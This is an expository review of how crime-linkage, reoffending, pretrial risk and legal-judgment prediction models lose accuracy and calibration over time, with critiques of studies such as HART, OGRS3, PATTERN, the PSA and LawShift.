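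The researchers recommend Map 5 for agencies with fewer staff. It found 29 links, or 43% of the total, by flagging 14% of pairs, about three times as many as random flagging of the same number of pairs would find. At an equal workload (last column of the table), Maps 2 and 3 also find 29 links. Map 5 looks more efficient in the other columns mainly because its cut-off is stricter. The counts are small, so the 95% intervals for recall are wide, running from about 32% to 54% for Map 5 and from 67% to 86% for Map 1.

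The paper says that the model cuts manual review by up to 80% while keeping over half of the genuine links. No row of the table shows both results. Map 5 removes 86% of the pairs but keeps only 43% of the links. Map 3 comes closest, removing 76% and keeping 57%. Judging from Map 3's two published points, a cut-off that removed 80% would keep almost exactly half. The claim is therefore roughly attainable, but only with a version that the researchers could not have known to choose without the later data.

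Even a true 80% saving would overstate the practical benefit, because nobody reviews every pair. For one index offence in the later batch, Map 5 would flag about 167 of the other 1,164 offences, and Map 1 about 686. At a 15% false positive rate, searching the full database of 37,000 cases would produce more than 5,000 flags per index offence. Analysts told Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues that they typically look at a subset of the highest-ranked crimes, so the researchers showed them the top 20.

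The top 20 offences in the ranking are under 2% of the later batch, and Zhan and colleagues do not report accuracy for that part of the ranking. An AUC averages over the whole ranking, most of which no analyst will reach. For example, Maps 2 and 5 have AUCs of 0.692 and 0.657, but they find the same number of links at a 15% false positive rate. A more useful measure would be how often the top 20 contains at least one true link.

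Ewanation (2023), in *Receiver operating characteristic curves in the crime linkage context*, distinguishes judging whether two crimes are linked from assigning a crime to the right series. Some linkage studies measure the latter. In one study of 248 arson cases, a model put 33% of them in the right series, compared with 3% expected by chance.

### Two different shares of linked pairs

Zhan and colleagues say that linked pairs make up 1.8% of potential comparisons, but the share in the later batch is 0.01%. If both figures described the same kind of data, the base rate would have fallen by a factor of about 180.

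Linked pairs almost certainly don't make up 1.8% of all possible pairs. Only 9% of the 11,970 solved offences, or about 1,080, belong to a series. Even if a single offender had committed all of these, they would make about 580,000 linked pairs, which is 0.8% of the 71.6 million possible pairs. If series average three offences, as in the researchers' small data set, the share of linked pairs within a fold would be close to 0.01%, much as in the later batch. The 1.8% therefore probably describes a set from which the researchers had dropped most of the unlinked pairs. The paper doesn't explain how they chose the pairs.

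If unlinked pairs were dropped at random, the cross-validation AUC is unaffected, but the precision is far too high. Suppose a model finds 79% of linked pairs and wrongly flags 15% of the others. When 1.8% of pairs are linked, about one flagged pair in 11 is a true link. When 0.01% are linked, it is about one in 1,900. In cross-validation, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision at different levels of recall, was 0.154 for Map 5 and 0.102 for logistic regression. Both figures depend on 1.8% of pairs being linked, and the paper reports no equivalent figures for the later offences.

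Zhan and colleagues call the model's score a probability, but they never compare it with the share of pairs that are linked, either before or after 2021. The score, exp(−D/3.3), depends only on D, the straight-line distance between the two codes. Training uses a different distance, which also includes the absolute differences between the codes and is therefore always longer. When two codes are 5 apart by the training measure, their straight-line distance is between 3.8 and 4.5, which gives a score between 0.26 and 0.32.

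The network can separate two unrelated offences as far as training requires and still give them a "probability" of over 25%. For the scores to work as probabilities in the later batch, they would have to average 0.01%, and a score that low requires a distance of about 31.

Analysts may well see such numbers. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues studied how six analysts used a related tool, LATIS, over 16 sessions. LATIS lists crimes with a predicted probability of linkage between 0 and 1 and draws a bar beside each. It uses five features, including similarity of behaviour and the time between offences. One analyst said the bars made likely links stand out. The researchers made sure each list of 20 contained at least one true link, so the sessions did not measure accuracy or calibration.

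The analysts checked the tool's suggestions. In 12 of the 16 sessions they opened a separate table of the offenders' behaviour at least ten times, and they noticed that one of the tool's charts contained wrong data. Checking can catch a score that is too high, because an analyst who reads the two files may see that they don't match. It doesn't help when a model has become outdated and a true link has dropped to 200th place, because nobody opens that file.

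### What could explain the fall

Zhan and colleagues point out that the later offences coincide with the aftermath of the pandemic, and conclude that agencies need to retrain such models periodically. But the training data run to November 2021, which includes the lockdowns, while most of the later cases date from after the restrictions ended. If offending had gone back to normal, the later cases should resemble most of the training data. The pandemic explanation works only if offenders' behaviour changed lastingly, and the study has no evidence that it did.

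Changes in coding, such as staff filling in more of the fields, would produce the same result. The researchers could check for this by comparing the share of ones in each column before and after 2021, or by asking today's staff to recode some old files.

The linked pairs also differ between the two periods. Police have had much less time to recognise series in the later batch, so its 68 pairs come from series that were quick to solve. They also leave out any offender whose other offences took place before the batch begins. Quickly solved series might be easier to link, because the offender was careless or repetitive, or harder, if police solved them with DNA and the offences had little behaviour in common. The direction of this bias is therefore unknown.

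Part of the fall may have come from a cross-validation score that was too high. The older data cover almost 32 years. If the offences were spread evenly over that time, two unrelated ones would be about ten and a half years apart on average, and only a quarter of unrelated pairs would be within four years. Most linked pairs are much closer together than that. Any detail that dates an offence to the 1990s or the 2010s, such as an old version of the form or a kind of phone, would then help the model tell linked pairs from unlinked ones. In the later batch, all offences come from the same few years, so these details don't help, and the AUC would fall even if neither offenders nor coders had changed.

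Zhan and colleagues could test this with the data they already have, by recalculating the cross-validation AUC for pairs no more than four years apart. If it dropped from 0.84 to about 0.7, most of the model's apparent ageing would be an effect of the comparison. If it stayed at 0.84, the evidence for a real change after 2021 would be much stronger. A reference model trained on the later offences would help show whether those cases are harder or the original model is out of date, but 68 linked pairs are too few to train one.

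The later test also compares new offences only with each other, whereas an analyst compares a new offence with the whole archive. This difference could matter as much as anything discussed above, because a national database exists to help analysts make links such as that between an offence from 2023 and one from 2016.

Outsiders will find it hard to settle these questions because the agency's data are confidential and the researchers planned to release only simplified code with simulated data. Some published details are also inconsistent. The paper reports that Map 5 removes 44.8% of the features, but going from 446 to 286 removes 35.9%. It also reports 21,740 parameters for the network, but connecting 446 inputs to 128 numbers takes 57,088 weights by itself. These are probably reporting errors, and they don't change the main result, but they make the model harder to reproduce from its description.

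### Other linkage studies

Many of the high scores in this field come from designs that ignore dates. *Testing the assumptions of crime linkage with stranger sex offenses* used 194 offences from 50 series, plus 50 one-off offences, which make 365 linked and 29,281 unlinked pairs. Linked pairs are 1.2% of the total because the researchers chose a sample in which most offences belonged to a series. The paper tested a logistic regression by leaving out one case at a time and training on all the rest, so almost all the training data came from the same years as the test case. It reported excellent accuracy.

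Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Crime Linkage*, applied the same approach to romance fraud, in which someone fakes a relationship with the victim to get money. They had 361 reports to Action Fraud, the UK's reporting centre, but police had solved only 61. Those 61 make 1,830 pairs, of which about 89 (4.9%) are linked. The researchers trained on 80% of the data and tested on 20%, so the test probably contained fewer than 20 linked pairs. A test by date would have been difficult because the times in the reports were mostly missing or inaccurate, and the researchers had to drop them. They then used their chosen model to predict links among the 300 unsolved cases.

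Judd and colleagues also summarise earlier results. A 2002 study of burglaries by Bennell and Canter reached an AUC of 0.81, and a 2017 comparison by Tonkin and colleagues, on sexual assaults from five countries, reached 0.87 with logistic regression and 0.91 with a Bayesian method. Zhan and colleagues got only 0.75 from logistic regression in cross-validation, which suggests that the choice of cases affects the score at least as much as the choice of method. Comparing a later-years AUC of 0.7 with 0.91 from another study therefore can't show how much a model's performance has declined over time.

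New York's police built a linkage tool, Patternizr, on a much larger scale and made it available to all their uniformed officers. Chohlas-Wood and Levine describe the tool, which covers burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies, in *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*. For each type of crime, they trained it on about 10,000 patterns (groups of crimes that investigators had attributed to the same offender) from 2006 to 2015. On historical examples, it fully rebuilt about a third of the test patterns and at least partly rebuilt about four fifths. Fewer than one in ten million possible pairs of crimes belong to a known pattern, a far lower share than in the British data.

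Patternizr's labels also depend on what investigators noticed. Chohlas-Wood and Levine explain that investigators spend most of their limited time on recent complaints in their own precincts, so they easily miss patterns that span the city or long periods. They hid precinct boundaries from the model to encourage matches across them, but crimes in a pattern that no investigator found are still labeled as unrelated. Once officers use the tool, it will influence which patterns they find. If the force later trains a new version on those patterns, or tests the old one on them, the labels will partly reflect the tool's own suggestions.

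## How well do arrest and reoffending models hold up on later people?

Arrest forecasts are easier to test on later cases than linkage scores, because the outcomes are more common and become known for nearly everyone once the follow-up ends. Only 68 linked pairs after 2021 were available to test the linkage model. In Durham, 1,765 custody events in 2013 were followed by a new serious offence within two years, which allows a much firmer test.

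### HART and the custody events of 2013

Urwin compared HART's results from the forest's built-in check on the 2008–2012 training data with the finished model's results on 2013 data.

| | Built-in check, 2008–2012 | Test on 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that proved correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious reoffenders whom HART had rated high-risk | 72.6% | 52.7% |
| "High" forecasts followed by a serious offence | 48.5% | 33.8% |
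| "Moderate" forecasts followed by a serious offence | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| "Low" forecasts followed by a serious offence | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| All custody events followed by a serious offence | 11.2% | 11.9% |

The drop in HART's overall accuracy, which Oswald and colleagues (including Urwin and HART's builder) call modest, looks larger when compared with a rule that forecasts "moderate" for every suspect. That rule would have been right 48.5% of the time in the training years and 48.4% in 2013, so HART's lead over it shrank from 20 percentage points to about 14.

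The outcomes were about as common in 2013 as before, so a base-rate shift explains almost none of this. HART got worse at identifying the people who went on to commit a serious offence. It rated 20% of them "moderate" in the training data and 41% in 2013. The pool of moderate-risk suspects for the Checkpoint programme would thus have held twice the expected share of future serious offenders.

The error that the force feared most, a "low" forecast for someone who then commits a serious offence, stayed at 2.4%. HART's builders had weighted the model to avoid it. Urwin concludes that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding this error. That is true of suspects rated low, but 88% of all suspects committed no serious offence, so a low rating raises the certainty from 88% to about 98%. The model gave slightly more "high" forecasts in 2013 (18.5% against 16.7%). Urwin writes that it became more cautious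 in response to a more difficult year, but the trees in a finished forest are fixed, so the increase probably came from more suspects having the features that those trees associate with serious offending.

### What differed besides the date

Only part of the fall from 72.6% to 52.7% is due to the passage of time. The built-in check tests each tree on custody events it didn't train on, but it may have trained on other events involving the same person. Suppose a man enters custody in March, May and August 2010 and the police arrest him for a robbery that December. All three events are labelled "high", and their features are almost identical. A tree trained on the March and August events will easily classify the May event correctly.

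The 2013 test has some of this overlap too, since a man in custody in early 2013 may also appear in the training data from late 2012. But the nearest training event is usually older, and its two-year window overlaps less with the test event's. Overlap should therefore inflate the accuracy measured by the built-in check more, especially for people who are often in custody. Suspects whom HART rated high-risk in 2013 had been in custody about 22 times before on average, compared with 0.4 times for those it rated low-risk. Accuracy fell most where repeat appearances are most common, as one would expect if overlap were part of the cause.

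Sexual offences, which HART nearly always counts as serious, also made up a steeply rising share of recorded crime in Durham between 2012 and 2015, and the share of violent offences rose as well. English police forces were tightening their recording during the same period. The total rate of serious reoffending hardly changed, but the mix of offences within it may have, and sexual offences may be harder to predict from a record of thefts and fights. Urwin looked closely at three suspects whom HART had rated low risk and who then counted as serious offenders. The police arrested one for rape and another for sexual offences involving a child, and took no further action in either case. The third was charged with arson and grievous bodily harm and was acquitted. Three cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that an arrest alone can be enough for the label "new serious offence".

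Urwin found only one comparable test of a random forest in criminal justice, by Barnes and Hyatt, on an American probation model. They tested the model on cases almost a decade older than its training data. Overall accuracy fell by 8.3 points to 57.8%, and the share of serious reoffenders the model identified fell from 61.4% to 35.0%. Losses on both older and later cases are equally consistent with conditions differing between periods and with the model's built-in check overestimating its accuracy.

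The force could have separated the two explanations without new data by rerunning the built-in check with each person's custody events kept together, either all inside a tree's training sample or all outside it. If accuracy on that check had come out near 63%, the passage of a year would have explained little of the drop.

### Chicago: the same forecast for people born a decade later

The Chicago cohort study avoids this problem because each person counts once. Using data on 1,057 people from the Chicago project, Montana and colleagues trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 and applied the models to those born in the mid-1990s. The models predicted whether a person would have an arrest on record in Illinois between the ages of 17 and 24. Interviewers had collected most of the features at about the same ages in both groups, so the comparison comes close to showing how the same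 child would have fared in a different decade.

The models used two sets of features. The basic set holds well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The full set adds measures such as anxiety, aggression, parents' education and neighbourhood crime, for a total of 35 features. The results below come from a plain logistic regression on the basic set and a lasso on the full set. A lasso is a logistic regression that shrinks weak coefficients, some of them to zero. Random forests and another regression that shrinks coefficients gave similar results.

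| | Tested on people born 1979–1988 | Tested on people born in the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, basic features | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| AUC, full set | 0.730 | 0.712 |
| Calibration slope, basic features | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Calibration slope, full set | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The calibration slope here is the slope of a line through zero relating the predicted probability of arrest to the actual outcome. A slope of 1 means the forecasts were right on average. The basic model's slope of 0.53 means that about 21% of people with a 40% forecast were arrested, so its forecasts were 89% too high (1/0.53 = 1.89). The full model's were 56% too high.

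The extra features added almost nothing in the older group, where the AUCs differ by 0.004, but the full model held up better in the younger one. That may be a reason to prefer a broad set of features, though Montana and colleagues changed the features and the method together, so the lasso's shrinkage could have produced the same benefit. The gap is also uncertain, because only 381 people in the whole sample had any arrest, and only some of them were in the younger group. With 100 arrests, the 95% confidence interval of an AUC near 0.70 extends about 0.06 on each side, so the full model's fall of 0.018 could easily be due to chance, but the calibration error is far too large to be.

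The older group's AUCs may also be a little high. Montana and colleagues describe cross-validation for the model trained on the younger group but not for the one trained on the older group, so the latter may have been tested on the same people it was trained on. With six basic risk factors, this would raise the AUCs only slightly.

### Why the probabilities suffered more than the ranking

Montana and colleagues fitted the basic model separately to each group, then compared the coefficients and the intercepts, which set the general level of risk.

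| | Born 1979–1988 | Born mid-1990s | P-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 | below 0.001 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Latino | 0.43 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.007 |

The intercept fell by 0.93, which lowers the chance of arrest from 32% to 15% for someone whose features are all zero. A constant shift in the log-odds like this makes the predicted probabilities wrong but doesn't change how people are ranked. The coefficients for being male and for low self-control hardly changed, and being male had the largest positive coefficient in the older group, so these two features still ranked people much as before.

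The AUC fell because other coefficients changed. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with lower risk in the older group and higher risk in the younger one. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of a future arrest, as did having a caregiver who was divorced, separated or widowed. Three of the ten coefficients changed by an amount that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Montana and colleagues warn that which coefficients change depends on the features in the model, so the immigrant result should not be read as a finding about immigrant families. They claim that the overall pattern of coefficients is unstable and that adjusting the intercept alone would not repair the model.

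A model can also have a reasonable AUC and still change which people it ranks as riskiest when it is trained on a different group. Montana and colleagues ranked the younger group twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group itself, and compared the riskiest quarter in each ranking. Across eight combinations of method and features, the two quarters shared an average of 53% of their members (range 44% to 64%). Two quarters chosen at random would share 25%. If an agency had prevention programme places for a quarter of these young people, nearly half of the places would go to different people depending on which group the model was trained on.

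Montana and colleagues compare this overlap with the overlap between different methods trained on the older group, which shared 65% to 98% of their riskiest quarter. They conclude that the change of generation caused the disagreement. The comparison is slightly biased against the older model, because the methods in the second test were all trained on the same people. Models trained on two random halves of one generation would also disagree somewhat, especially in a sample this small, so some of the missing 47% may be noise. The overlap between two such halves would be the right benchmark.

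### Race, earlier arrests and drugs

The result could have been a side effect of racial differences, so Montana and colleagues repeated the test within three groups. In the younger cohort, the basic model overpredicted in every group, with a slope of 0.45 for the 242 participants who were white or of another background, 0.60 for the 386 Black participants and 0.49 for the 424 Latino participants. In the older cohort, it was well calibrated in all three. Multiplying everyone's forecast by a single correction of 0.53 would leave the younger cohort's forecasts about 12% too low for Black participants and about 18% too high for participants who were white or of another background, although with groups of this size the differences between the slopes may be partly due to chance.

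Real risk tools rely heavily on a person's record, which the basic model lacks. Montana and colleagues therefore added a feature for any arrest at age 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but the forecasts were still 67% and 35% too high. Using arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests from 22 to 24 gave similar results, as did using arrests from 10 to 16. The model also overpredicted for people with very low self-control and for those it ranked in the top quarter for risk, so the change wasn't limited to low-risk young people.

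Leaving out drug arrests made almost no difference. Adding the poverty rate and other census figures for the neighbourhoods where participants lived at ages 9, 13 and 17 didn't help either.

These results come from one city during a long fall in arrests. If arrests had been rising, the same kind of model would presumably have erred in the other direction. The sample also represents Chicago's children in general, whereas most tools score people who have already been arrested or convicted. Montana and colleagues expect similar problems with that group, but say the next step is to test this.

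### Sixteen years on: the English probation tools

One of those tests, over a long interval, comes from England and Wales, where the probation service uses the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3 (OGRS3), to predict whether a person will commit an offence within two years that leads to a conviction or formal caution. It uses fixed facts such as age, gender and criminal history. Its developers built it on people from the first three months of 2002. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, checked it on people who started a community sentence in the second half of 2018. They allowed about two more years after the follow-up for courts to deal with the last offences.

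They tested the service's other tools on the same people. They judged calibration by comparing the average forecast with the actual rate. For discrimination, they used a measure related to the AUC that also accounts for how soon people reoffended.

| Tool | Predicts | Built on people from | Calibration in 2018 | Discrimination in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGRS3 | any reoffending | early 2002 | good | good |
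| OVP1 | violence | 2002–2004 | good | acceptable |
| RSR SNSV | serious violence | 2005–2008 | good | good |
| OGRS4/V (never put into use) | violence | 2005–2008 | small error | good |
| OSP/C | sexual offences with contact | up to March 2008 | very large error | acceptable |
| OSP/I | offences with indecent images of children | up to March 2008 | large error | excellent |

OGRS3, the oldest tool in the table, is among the best. Its average forecast was about right 16 years after its training cases, while the Chicago model's forecasts were 89% too high for people born about a decade later. A model's age alone therefore doesn't explain how well its forecasts hold up.

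One possible explanation is that OGRS3 scores people whom a court has just sentenced. When police make fewer arrests for minor matters, fewer people reach that stage, but those who do may be as likely to reoffend as their predecessors were. California's arrest records are consistent with this, since fewer people there had arrests for violent felonies while the number of offences per arrested person hardly changed. Another possible explanation is that criminal records partly reflect changes in arrest rates. Someone who grew up in a period with fewer arrests will have a shorter record and therefore a lower score, whereas a poor childhood raises the Chicago model's score by the same amount however many arrests police make. Adding earlier arrests improved the Chicago slopes, which supports this explanation, but the remaining error shows that arrest history does not fully protect a model against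 such changes.

Luck may also have helped OGRS3. The fall in charging rates described earlier should have made its forecasts too high. If they were about right on average, something else may have offset that error, and the two may not cancel out again.

The two sexual offending tools, OSP/C and OSP/I, forecast too little reoffending, the opposite error from the Chicago model's. OSP/I separated higher-risk men from lower-risk men better than any other tool in the set, yet its average forecast was far from the actual rate. OSP/C also ranked people less well than earlier research had found. Craik and colleagues left the causes to a companion study. Victims' greater willingness to report and better recording are possible causes, since either would raise the rate of proven sexual offending.

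The total score that officials see for serious reoffending is the sum of the scores from the violence tool and the two sexual offending tools. Its error was small, so checking only the total would have missed most of the problems with the sexual offending tools.

### PATTERN in American federal prisons

US federal prisons score prisoners with PATTERN, a points system that sorts them into minimum, low, medium and high risk. Those at minimum or low risk can earn extra time credits. The law that created PATTERN requires a yearly check of the tool. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) follows 40,293 people for three years after they left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. Reoffending meant any new arrest, except for minor traffic offences, or a return to federal custody.

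PATTERN ranked people by risk about as well in the later group as in earlier ones. Its AUC over three years was 0.775 for men and 0.776 for women, and for violent reoffending it was 0.770 and 0.745. The *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives AUCs between 0.75 and 0.79 for earlier groups. The share of men who reoffended rose from 9.6% at minimum risk to 31.4% at low risk, 58.9% at medium risk and 77.5% at high risk. The follow-up included the pandemic, which doesn't seem to have affected the ranking.

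This is a mild test of how well PATTERN holds up over time, though, because the new group comes directly after the people in earlier reviews, who were released up to September 2018. PATTERN also gives points and levels instead of probabilities, so the review has no forecast to compare with the 46.8% of men who reoffended. The review describes the group's features and outcomes as generally consistent with earlier ones, which suggests that there was no large shift in base rates. Nobody in the group acted on a PATTERN score, because the researchers calculated the scores afterwards from prison records. Prisoners now have a reason to complete the programmes that lower their points. If some do so only for the credits, completing a programme may become a weaker sign of low risk, and only data from later groups can show whether this happens.

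The review scored each prisoner twice, using the first and last assessments of their prison sentence. For men's general reoffending, the AUC was 0.739 with the first assessment and 0.775 with the last. Both scores used the same weights, so the difference comes from the updated features, which include current age, recent misconduct and completed courses. An agency that relied on a score from the start of a long sentence would lose about as much ranking accuracy as many models lose with age.

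The National Institute of Justice also found that the general tools overpredicted for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners with the same score, as earlier versions had. The AUC for the whole population can stay steady despite such errors, which seem to have been present from the start.

### Static-99R: a stable order and changing rates

Static-99R estimates the risk that a man convicted of a sexual offence will commit another. An assessor adds up points for facts such as age and past offences, then looks up the total in a table of reoffending rates, which the developers call norms. The points rank men by risk and the table gives the probability, so the developers can replace one without the other.

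*Testing the Static-99R as a risk screen* (Sandbukt et al., 2020) describes the tool's ability to rank men by risk as robust across settings and samples. Its predicted reoffending rates have needed more attention. The "R" stands for "revised", because the developers of the original Static-99 reconsidered how much weight to give age. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011), the study behind that revision, gives as one reason that older people had become a larger part of the prison and probation population, which is the case-mix problem described earlier.

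Lee and Hanson (*Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences implied by Static-99R*) expected the reoffending rate at the middle score to vary between samples when they set out to update the norms, but expected the tool's discrimination, its ability to rank men by risk, to be stable. Helmus, Lee and colleagues (*Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*, 2021) replaced the 2016 edition with new five-year rates and added ten-year ones. An assessor who still used the 2016 tables after 2021 would have ranked men in the same order as a colleague with the new tables, but might have told the court a different probability of reoffending.

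The evidence that the ranking is stable comes from many samples, drawn from different countries and kinds of offender. It is good evidence that the ranking holds across these groups, but less direct evidence that it holds over time, because a difference between two samples can reflect the place as easily as the date.

### Bail reform and "zombie predictions"

Bail reform is meant to change the outcomes that risk tools predict, which was not the case in the prison and probation examples. In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a score for the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. The same courts have been sending reminders, offering supervision and giving up money bail to reduce those outcomes. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead*, a draft article from March 2018, argue that tools trained on data from before the reforms will make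 "zombie predictions" that overstate risk after them.

Many people miss court because they forget, can't leave work or don't know where to go, not because they are fleeing, and a reminder helps them. In a New York City experiment, text messages cut missed court dates by 21% to 26%. A model trained on people who got no messages predicts what a defendant would do without a reminder.

Even a short stay in jail can make someone lose a job or a home and make a new offence more likely. In a study cited by Koepke and Robinson, Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson estimated that immediately releasing 40,000 defendants held on the lowest bail amount in Harris County, Texas, between 2008 and 2013 would have led to 1,600 fewer felonies and 2,400 fewer misdemeanours. If a court stops jailing such people, the risk among released defendants should fall below the level estimated from the old data. Courts may then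 respond to inflated scores with stricter conditions, such as frequent reporting in person, which can make low-risk people more likely to fail.

Reform can also make a tool's risk estimates too low. A court that releases more people will release some whom judges used to detain as too dangerous, and the old data contain no outcomes for them. Whether the estimates end up too high or too low depends on which effect is larger, and that has to be measured.

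Koepke and Robinson discuss the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, which sorts defendants into four categories. Its developers published a revised version in October 2012, and the state passed a broad bail reform in May 2013.

| Category | New offence: expected | Denver 2013 | Mesa 2014 | Missed court: expected | Denver 2013 | Mesa 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest risk) | 9% | 3% | 11% | 5% | 7% | 7% |
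| 2 | 20% | 8% | 21% | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| 3 | 31% | 15% | 25% | 23% | 16% | 13% |
| 4 (highest risk) | 42% | 18% | 28% | 49% | 20% | 15% |

In Denver, new offences were less than half as common as expected in every category. Assuming released defendants were spread across the categories in the same way as all defendants, the forecast rate would have been 27%, and the actual rate was 12%. The AUC implied by the four categories would have been 0.64 in the developers' data and 0.63 in Denver. For missed court dates, the actual rate was also below the forecast (14% against 24%), but the implied AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.60. The top category became much less distinct from the others, and the bottom one got slightly worse.

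These figures show that the tool overstated risk in Denver, but they are poor evidence that the reform was the reason. By 2012, before the new law, 49% of Denver's defendants were already in the two highest categories, where the developers had expected 31%, so the tool fitted the city badly from the start. In 2014, the first full year after the law, the new offence rates in the four categories were 4%, 7%, 14% and 20%, almost the same as in 2013. If the reform had cut the risk sharply, the 2014 rates should have been lower. The rates also cover only people whom judges released. If judges jailed the category 4 defendants who worried them most, the rest would look safer than forecast even without the reform.

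The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 American jurisdictions use, has also had mixed results. Its developers built it using about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. In a later validation that Koepke and Robinson cite, 30% of defendants with the highest score for missing court did so, compared with 40% in the original data. Court reminders could explain that gap, since reducing missed appearances by 26% would turn 40% into 30%. But the same reduction would turn the 10% expected at the lowest score into 7%, and the actual figure was 12%. The forecasts for new arrests were close. At the highest score, 52% of defendants were arrested again, compared with a forecast of 55%, and at the fourth of the six levels, 34% were, compared with a forecast of 30%.

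Chicago's court figures differ more from the developers' data. *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray*, published by The Appeal, reports that 24% of released Cook County defendants with the highest PSA score for new crime faced another charge between October 2017 and December 2018, compared with 55% in the developers' data. Among defendants with a warning flag for violence, 1% faced a new violent charge, compared with 0.5% of those without the flag. Cook County began to avoid money bail in September 2017, so the timing fits Koepke and Robinson's argument. However, the developers counted new arrests while the court counted new charges, and many arrests never lead to a charge. Cook County also contributed no data to the tool, so the two sets of figures differ in place as well as date.

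Results from two states cast doubt on the reform explanation as a general rule. In a Kentucky study of more than 160,000 people from 2013 and 2014, 3% of released defendants with the violence flag were arrested for a new violent offence. In New Jersey, which had almost abolished money bail in 2017, the figure for the highest risk category was 14%, while the developers' data had shown 7% for the highest violence score. The two categories may not match exactly, but if New Jersey's reform had mainly lowered risk, its rate should have been below the developers' figure. A spokesman for the New Jersey courts suggested that release rates explain some of the difference between states. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, Cook County 84% and Kentucky 69%.

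Arnold Ventures, the foundation that created the PSA, responded to the criticism by saying that the tool works the same way wherever a court uses it, and that courts can consider local circumstances when they decide which conditions go with each score. This answers a concern about ranking, but it doesn't help a judge who reads "high risk" as a 55% chance of a new arrest when the local figure is 24%. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, accepted that courts could improve accuracy by regularly adjusting the scores to local results. But he doubted that many collect the data, and asked how many judges know the rate of missed court dates in their own court.

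In New Jersey in 2017, judges released 7.5% of defendants without conditions, compared with the 27% planners had expected, and detained 18%, compared with an expected 5%. Koepke and Robinson write that inflated risk scores could explain these gaps, but so could more serious charges or stricter judges, and that they lack the outcome data to choose between these explanations.

A study of one court before and after a reform, using the same tool and the same definition of a new offence, would be much more informative than any of these. It would report how many defendants the court released in each risk category. Reminders allow an even better comparison, because a court can text them to a random half of its defendants. The tool's forecasts should then be about right for the half without reminders and too high for the other half. If they are too high for both, the error was there before the reminders.

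## What do changes in the law do to classifiers that read court decisions?

Suppose a country treats theft as a serious offence when the goods are worth at least 1,000 euros, and its courts hear 1,000 theft cases a year. The goods are worth less than 1,000 euros in 400 cases, between 1,000 and 2,000 in 300, and more than 2,000 in the other 300. A classifier trained on past judgments has learned the rule perfectly. Parliament then raises the threshold to 2,000 euros. Under the new law, the classifier still labels the 300 cases in the middle group as serious, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 70%, even though thieves, police and judges behave as before.

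A change in the law is the clearest form of concept shift, because the same facts lead to a different outcome from a known date. Changes in how judges read an unchanged law are much harder to demonstrate. Santosh and colleagues, who worked with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, point out that a researcher would need nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find.

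The law that applies in a criminal case can depend on the date of the offence as well as the date of the judgment. In most legal systems, a harsher criminal law covers only acts committed after it came into force, while defendants often benefit from a milder one passed before their judgment. In the first years after a harsher law, courts therefore decide some cases under the old rules and others under the new ones. Researchers who want to measure the law's effect also need the date of each offence.

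Some amendments harm a classifier's predictions more than others. If the theft classifier also ranks cases by the value of the goods, the order is still right after the threshold changes, and the court only has to move the cut-off. If the new law makes the victim's age matter for the first time, the classifier has probably learned nothing useful about age. A new offence is worse still, because a classifier that picks a charge from those in its training data can never pick one created later. For example, Ukraine created the offences of collaboration and aiding the aggressor state after the full-scale invasion of 2022, so such a classifier trained on earlier cases can never pick either.

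Developers can give a classifier the text of the law along with the facts. An amendment then changes only the input, and the correct outcome for a given set of facts and a given law stays the same. But the classifier must still apply wording it never saw in training.

### Tests on criminal law

Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, tested five leading models on revisions to criminal statutes. They divided each article of law into six parts, including who commits the act, what they do, under what conditions, and the sentence, and defined 31 types of revision, such as widening the scope of an offence, adding a condition or changing the length of a sentence.

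Few judgments are available as labels for newly revised laws, so Han and colleagues checked whether a model's output changed in the way the revision required. If a revision removes an act from an offence, for example, the prediction should change for someone who committed that act and stay the same for everyone else. The models were reliable when the outcome should have stayed the same but did poorly when it should have changed. Their reliability on the unchanged outcomes is weak evidence of skill, because a model unaffected by the revision would also pass those tests.

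Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the sentence. All the models did better when a case stated the relevant change explicitly than when it paraphrased the change, which suggests that they partly matched keywords. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a benchmark of Taiwanese law, describes the failure as a return to outdated legal concepts from the models' training data. These results date from 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so the size of the problem may have changed.

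*LawShift* isolates the effect of a revision but doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier loses on the cases a court receives. Measuring that loss requires dated judgments. *NitiBench+* (2026), a study of Thai law, audited 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Only 10 give the date of every item, and none grades a model on which version of a statute it applies.

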